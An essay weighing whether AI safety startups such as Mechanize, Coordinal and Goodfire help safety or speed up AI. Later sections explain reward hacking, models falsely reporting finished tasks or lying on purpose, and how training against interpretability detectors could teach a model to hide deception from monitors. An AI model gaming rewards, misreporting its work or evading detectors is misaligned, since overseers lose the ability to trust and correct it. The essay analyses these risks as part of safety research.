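Barnett defended the company in the same discussion, arguing that automating software engineering was unlikely to set off a runaway acceleration of AI and that faster progress was probably good in any case. Barnett expected it to bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. In November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics had no standard argument they could respond to.

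If Mechanize's founders meant what they said, they disagreed with most of the safety community about the risk and weren't corrupted by commercial pressure. Epoch's director also favoured faster AI development on balance. Because Mechanize was never a safety company and its founders came from Epoch, a nonprofit, it is poor evidence that safety companies drift from their mission. The case more strongly suggests that money given to reduce AI risk can support people who go on to speed up AI. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, had given Epoch $9 million.

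Mechanize sells RL environments to the leading labs and currently focuses on automating software engineering. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists a $9.1 million share sale in April 2026 that valued the company at $500 million.

A commenter on Kidd's post described helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, recruit people through workshops between 2018 and 2020. The clearest effect was on a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety, had decided to work on it by the end, and a few months later took a capabilities job at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, but warned that recruiters have little time to get to know people and almost no control over what those people do later.

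Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni worked on capabilities at frontier labs. The thread also contains a more alarming figure of 27%, which first appeared there as the share at frontier labs. The corrected version is the share at for-profit companies of any kind, counting only the alumni who work on AI safety. Since they make up 80% of all alumni, the share of the total is

0.80 × 0.27 ≈ 22%

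These people do safety work, so the figure doesn't measure how much talent the field loses to capabilities. It also doesn't show whether their work makes AI safer or mainly makes their employers look responsible. Kidd thought the work did good overall, but conceded that some of the companies alumni join now might later turn out to be harmful, as the commenter felt OpenAI had.

### Two harmful startups against 150 organisations

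Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, criticised *AI safety undervalues founders* more broadly. He saw the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind as the central examples of AI safety founders, followed by those who started Mechanize. He wanted more organisations, but thought they should come from people who had shown good strategic judgement, usually by writing in public. He argued that if the field simply encouraged young people to found something, many would end up selling vaguely safety-related RL environments to big labs, which he guessed would make things worse.

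Kidd knew of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, and set them against about 150 organisations that promote safety:

2 ÷ 152 ≈ 1.3%

This number is reassuring but incomplete. Kidd counted startups that sell data for reinforcement learning and expected there were other harmful ones. The count also excludes the frontier labs, which were Habryka's main examples. And it compares companies with a group that includes many nonprofits, so it can't show how often safety companies turn out to be harmful.

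Counting organisations also gives a tiny research group the same weight as a huge company. If each of the 150 organisations did one unit of good and the two startups each did 100 units of harm, the net result would be 50 units of harm, even though nearly 99% of the organisations had helped.

Habryka added that selling RL environments had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one to two years. Kidd made the original count in November 2025, so the period runs until November 2027.

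In the discussion of Thibodeau's post, Habryka gave a reason to expect safety-minded founders to be more likely than others to start a seriously harmful company. Most startups are good for the world, Habryka wrote, and only a few do serious harm. But people in this community differ from other founders mainly in anticipating very powerful AI, and AI that speeds up research, earlier than others. If they start to look for profit, their advantage is in those technologies.

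### Limited losses and unlimited harm

A commenter named Cleo replied to Kidd that the usual case for backing many risky startups doesn't apply to AI safety, because there is no limit to the harm a safety company might do. Investors can profit from a varied collection of very risky companies because they can lose only the money they put in, while their gains have no limit.

In a hypothetical portfolio, an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 safety startups. Ninety-eight fail without affecting anyone's safety. One succeeds and makes AI safer, and another succeeds after turning to capabilities work. The investor's stake in each of the two successful companies grows to $150 million.

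| Outcome | Companies | Investor's gain or loss | Good or harm to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without effect | 98 | −$98 million | 0 |
| Succeeds and improves safety | 1 | +$149 million | +100 units |
| Succeeds in capabilities work | 1 | +$149 million | −300 units |
| Total | 100 | +$200 million | −200 units |

The investor triples the original $100 million, but the world is worse off. Backing more companies would make the result more predictable without improving the average. With the same proportions, a thousand companies would earn the investor ten times as much and do ten times the harm.

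Cleo also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step on their own, the person who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to take it. If nineteen of twenty founders reject an idea as too dangerous, the twentieth can still start the company. For these reasons Cleo thought safety founders should avoid risk, whereas venture investors prefer founders who seek it.

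The argument shows that a portfolio like this *can* do harm overall, not that real ones do. If the harmful company in the table did 50 units of harm instead of 300, the total would be a gain of 50. Kidd addressed the size of this harm in reply, arguing that so many people and so much money are already pushing AI capabilities forward that a small company can hardly add enough to outweigh its expected good. Kidd's exceptions were a new frontier AI company, a "toxic" advocacy group, and perhaps Mechanize and Calaveras.

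Kidd's reply seems right for most safety startups. A company whose monitoring software doesn't sell will probably do no harm beyond wasting its investors' money. But investors want their companies to grow, and the successful ones are most able to do harm. The reply is therefore more convincing for a company that would still sell monitoring software at a hundred times its size than for one that might use its growth to train frontier models.

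### Anthropic

Both sides use Anthropic as their example. Former OpenAI employees founded it out of concern about safety, and by May 2026 it had a record valuation of $965 billion, according to Fortune. StrictlyVC's *Anthropic files to go public* reported that its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion, and that it might go public in the autumn.

Sceptics see Anthropic as an example of what happens when people who fear AI build a company around it. In the exchange with Kidd, Habryka argued that safety work at the labs had made little difference, and that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as safe as anything Anthropic was making. Habryka also thought that working at labs had pressured many safety researchers into understating the risks. Kidd thought Anthropic's safety work had some value and wanted more people to work on safeguards for its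 future models. Other supporters point to the company's public stand against mass surveillance and some uses of autonomous weapons, which attracted attention partly because the company was so important.

The disagreement depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If the other labs would have moved just as fast and taken less care, Anthropic may have helped. If competition from Anthropic made them all move faster, it may have done more harm than all the small safety startups together could undo.

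Anthropic is less useful for predicting what will happen to a company like Apollo, because Anthropic intended to build frontier models from the start. A commenter on Thibodeau's post first claimed that every company founded by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, but then limited the claim to frontier companies that build general-purpose AI. The commenter now thought that companies were probably good for the world if they provided a narrow, useful service and had almost no chance of speeding up AGI.

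## Which products help safety more than they speed up AI

Few of the companies that safety-minded founders want to start are so clearly harmless. Software that automates research or changes how models are trained might speed up AGI as well as safety. Thibodeau, who had gone back and forth for three years about building something of this kind, described reactions to such plans in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* People say that an evals company does the labs' work for them, that jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) will be fixed anyway, and that automating research is just capabilities work. Sometimes the same person gave Thibodeau the opposite opinion a month later.

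### What people told Thibodeau

Habryka gave the most relaxed answer. He guessed that almost any technology startup run by reasonable people could be net positive, except for companies that bet on building AGI or automating AI research. He thought that the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno were good for the world, and that Elicit, an AI research assistant, wasn't making it much worse. Other users pointed out that Thibodeau had asked about companies meant to help with safety. Habryka agreed that making a company *substantially* positive for safety was a very different question, so his answer is mostly about how founders can avoid doing harm.

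A more pessimistic commenter was confident that the median idea someone believes to be net positive is net negative. The same commenter made a broader charge against safety-conscious founders, but once narrowed to frontier companies, it gives this claim little support, because the record of frontier labs is weak evidence about products such as monitoring software. Founders also don't pick ideas at random, and if they can tell good ideas from bad ones, it doesn't matter much that the median is bad.

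Another commenter sorted companies by type and rated those working on interpretability, alignment, evals or security, such as Goodfire and Gray Swan, as positive. The negative group consisted of companies trying to build AGI without a serious commitment to safety and those that sped up AI or worsened the race without a compensating benefit. The neutral or debatable group included companies that apply AI to a specific problem, such as Midjourney and the coding tool Cursor. It also included Anthropic, because it combines frontier models with heavy investment in alignment.

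A company's field is a useful first guide, but a company can change what it does within that field. Cursor, for example, now builds its own training environments for AI models, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around the training-environment business for Epoch AI's newsletter.

### AE Studio's reply and its survey

In 2024, AE Studio responded to the general worry that safety startups could speed up AI. It accepted that they could advance capabilities directly, increase demand for AI, or turn into capabilities companies. But it expected any capabilities progress they added to be negligible, because far more researchers work on capabilities than on alignment. It also thought safety startups might draw money and talent away from companies that would ignore alignment.

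The argument works for a startup that adds only its own staff's work. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on safety, and a startup's ten employees divide their time equally between the two. They add 5% to the work on safety and only 0.05% to the work on capabilities. But a product can also change how much its customers get done. If the startup sells a tool that makes each of the 10,000 capabilities researchers 1% more productive, it adds the equivalent of

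10,000 × 0.01 = 100

researchers, as many as the whole safety field.

AE Studio also cited its own survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed, somewhat or strongly, that nobody should do alignment research if there is "some probability" that it would also advance capabilities. Most therefore rejected a blanket ban, but they might still object to a particular product, since "some probability" could mean anything from a remote chance to near certainty. The statement was also about research, whereas a company may have to keep selling whatever its customers like. Many respondents would have been judging whether their own work should be allowed. Even a unanimous survey would show only what researchers believe about the effect on capabilities, and the two sides disagree about how large that effect is.

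### Four tests for a product

Nobody in Thibodeau's thread proposed a full set of criteria, but most of the disagreements come down to four questions:

- Does the product make models more capable in general? In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn asks for products that speed up safety "directly and differentially", which means by more than they speed up everything else.
- Would the labs build it anyway? If so, the company has little counterfactual impact, whether good or bad.
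- Who pays? A company will tend to improve whatever its customers and investors pay for.
- Does selling it weaken it as a safety tool? A test for dishonesty is less informative once developers have trained their models to pass it.

A product can do well on one test and badly on another, as the records of several companies show.

### RL environments

An RL environment gives a model a set of actions and something to act on, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task might be to make a table of revenue by region. The model tries the task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful strategies more likely.

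The buyers are mostly AI labs. Barber and Denain found that a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and that contracts often reach six or seven figures a quarter. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Office work, such as filing reports and updating customer records, was a major growth area. Mechanize, which works in this market, is the kind of company Habryka feared young founders would drift into building.

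The labs openly want environments that make models more capable. Anthropic advertised a job on a team that aims to improve the "intelligence" of its public models, and the work includes managing outside vendors. Selling to such a team looks bad on the first test. On the second, a vendor of ordinary environments does less harm, because the labs were already doing more of the work themselves, partly to save money and partly to keep their training priorities secret. But a vendor of safety environments also deserves less credit, because Anthropic's own researchers build environments that train its model Claude to be harmless and honest.

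A commenter on Kidd's post nevertheless argued that environments meant to improve behaviour were net positive, though worse than most technical safety work for people who understand the field well. Current models often claim to have finished a task when they haven't, usually for no sinister reason. This gives cover to a model that lies on purpose. Suppose a monitor flags every false report of success, and in 10,000 tasks a model makes 1,000 careless false reports and 5 deliberate ones. Only

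5 ÷ 1,005 ≈ 0.5%

of the flags point to deliberate deception, so people will probably ignore them. If better training cuts the careless reports to 10, the share becomes 5 ÷ 15, or about 33%, and someone can investigate every flag. This works only if the training doesn't also teach the model to hide its deliberate lies.

Badly built environments can make behaviour worse. A model may get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, it may fix a bug by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, reinforcement learning can make models more persistent and more inclined to look for unlikely solutions, which also makes them more prone to hacks. A vendor that closes such loopholes helps safety. But vendors already have a commercial reason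 to close them, because the people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. Closing them also makes the training better at teaching skills.

The main downside the commenter saw was that better-behaved models would make the labs look more competent than they are and prevent some early accidents that might have served as warnings. Someone who replied in the thread was more sceptical about what founders would build. They imagined a company selling an environment for navigating Wikipedia as a safety product because it reduces hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), when it was really just an effort to improve capabilities.

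I expect the grader to show whether a training environment helps safety more than it speeds up AI. An environment that penalises a model for lying about its results on a familiar task mainly makes it more honest, while one that rewards it for completing a new kind of task mainly teaches it a skill.

Vendors also have limited control over how customers use their products. The same environment can be used to train a model or to test it, and vendors often don't know which their customers are doing. One employee estimated that requests for training outnumbered requests for testing by 10 or 20 to 1. A lab may therefore train a model on an environment that was sold as a test of honesty, which makes a good score much weaker evidence that the model is honest.

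### Coordinal and AISafety.com

Coordinal Research, which Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta formed after Catalyze's pilot, wanted to automate safety research. A researcher would ask the system to replicate a result with some change, and it would write the code, run the experiments and return a report with a record of what it had done. Mehta reasoned that AI would speed up research anyway, so safety research should benefit early.

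The founders couldn't settle on a legal form. They had been moving towards a nonprofit in April 2025, but grants were slow, and Mehta spent a day registering an ordinary Delaware company instead. Mehta told donors on Manifund that their $125,000 would become a SAFE, much as Seldon had offered its donors, and that the company would adopt a PBC structure later. The SAFE was a "most favoured nation" one, which lets the holder claim any better terms the company later offers someone else. More than half the money had to go on computing and contractors, and Mehta estimated that the rest would pay two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months.

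Thibodeau and Mehta parted ways in October 2025. Early in 2026, Mehta tried one last time to prove that the system worked, using RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research engineering tasks from the nonprofit METR. A score of 0 matches the starting solution, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. In a month, with about $30,000 of computing, Mehta raised the system's average score, excluding outliers, from 0.547 to 1.624. The system scored significantly above the reference on only three of the seven tasks, so a few very high scores must account for much of that average.

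The result was technically impressive, but RE-Bench measures AI research engineering in general, so a system that does well on it could help a capabilities team as much as a safety team. Thibodeau had heard this objection. The effect on either kind of work was probably small, because newer models soon matched or beat the scores without Coordinal's help. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had already overtaken an early version of the system, and a tool Mehta built for managing several agents at once more or less became a standard feature of Claude Code. Mehta concluded that labs build most safety tools of this kind by default, and faster than an outsider can.

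Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, showed interest in a related project to replicate research automatically. Mehta sent it a one-year budget of $1 million, and it declined in April 2026, citing too little research experience. Mehta and the other safety founders at an accelerator called 50/50 found that most of the for-profit safety work investors would fund was security middleware, software that sits between a model and whatever uses it. Landes and Mawby might welcome this, since many of the layers they want startups to protect are middleware. But a founder whose product isn't middleware has to give up much of the original plan to get funded.

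Coordinal had other problems. Mehta was doing three people's jobs and went through two co-founder splits in four months, and a friend Mehta showed the product to couldn't work out how to use it. A better-run company might have lasted longer, but it would still have been competing with Claude Code.

Søren Elverlin's startup AISafety.com had failed in a similar way three years earlier. Elverlin writes in *Retrospective* that the company planned to automate office tasks with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in exchange for data about where the model failed. Elverlin suspected that such models couldn't reason strategically and hoped the data would show their limits. Elverlin also strongly opposed advancing capabilities and so kept the company as quiet as possible, which made it harder to find investors and customers.

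One large company paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project and was very satisfied, but the project didn't produce the data Elverlin wanted. The customer then started its own rival project, and Microsoft was planning to put language models into Office. After GPT-4, the failures seemed to have come from GPT-3's limited abilities rather than any deeper weakness in strategic reasoning, which ended the research idea. Elverlin closed the business in April 2023, after spending 18 months and $55,000 of personal savings on it.

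Both companies did badly on the second test, because larger firms were building very similar products. AISafety.com also shows the problem with the third test. Its customer was paying for automated paperwork, so even a happy customer gave Elverlin no evidence that the safety research was worthwhile.

### Goodfire and training with interpretability

Interpretability seemed the safest choice in 2025. One commenter in Thibodeau's thread called anything that improved it a "no brainer", and another's only caveat was that it had to provably improve interpretability, not just make people think it did. Ho's company, Goodfire, was on the list of positive companies.

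In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion from investors including Juniper Ventures, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The round equals 60% of the $250 million Kran had counted for AI safety in 2024, although some of the money will pay for scientific work, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in a biological model. The company also planned to put more effort into training models. It had already advertised new ways to "train, and align" models when it announced its previous round.

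Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Training normally teaches a model everything in an example, wanted or not. A model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire uses interpretability to split each training update into labeled parts, such as "arithmetic" and "pirate speech", so that a developer can keep the first and discard the second. Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model still learns it in another way, but McGrath wrote that other methods do work.

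Critics call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", a phrase that Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, applied to Goodfire's plan. Suppose a model deceives its users in 10% of conversations, and a detector that reads its internal activity catches 90% of those cases. The detector flags 9% of conversations. Developers then train the model to avoid being flagged, and the rate falls to 1%. Two very different things could have happened:

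| After training | Conversations with deception | Share the detector catches | Conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deceives less | 1.1% | 90% | 1% |
| The model hides it better | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The developers see the same 1% in both cases, but in the second there is as much deception as before and they have lost most of their ability to detect it.

McGrath agreed that simple versions of the method fail like this, but gave two answers. The first was an experiment in which Goodfire used a probe, a small detector of this kind, to reward a model for hallucinating less. Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training couldn't earn a reward by rearranging its internal activity. Hallucinations fell by half, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model. This is good evidence that the failure isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence about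 deception, because people can check a false statement against the facts but may have nothing to check a capable model's hidden aims against.

McGrath's second answer was to use one set of interpretability tools for training and keep a different set for testing. The training tools would have to use little compute, while the testing tools could be slow and thorough. He admitted that such solutions were still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model. He also noted that if all the tools rest on the same assumptions about how models work, training against one set could weaken the other.

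In the discussion of Benson's question, Steven Byrnes thought some ways of connecting interpretability to training might be very helpful. He compared them to human compassion, which responds to what we believe about a friend's suffering and doesn't wear off with age. The user JBlack replied to Benson that choosing among the parts of an update would help only if developers could correctly interpret all of them, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts they didn't understand.

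Nobody is close to meeting that condition. When Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argued in October 2026 that models might be easier to understand than researchers had thought, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understood less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to Newsroom America (2026). A less risky use of the same science is to find the training examples that cause bad behaviour and change them. In September, Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes open models, described how Goodfire had done this with Ai2's training data and tested fixes that kept the broader capability gains.

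Whether Goodfire passes the third test depends on whom it sells to. In a LessWrong exchange in February, a critic asked McGrath whether the frontier labs would be among its main customers. McGrath thought this highly unlikely because, with so few labs, each could dictate terms, and any of them could copy the method and stop needing Goodfire. He would not rule out selling to them, since he thought tools for monitoring models in use were almost certainly harmless. The critic thought a lab was more likely to buy the company.

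By November, OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times the startup's February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the talks also covered a possible partnership. Anthropic was already one of Goodfire's backers.

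McGrath had told the critic that even a good technique is worthless unless someone uses it when it matters, and OpenAI could use Goodfire's tools on some of the world's most capable models. As the owner, OpenAI would also decide which tools to train against and which to keep for testing.
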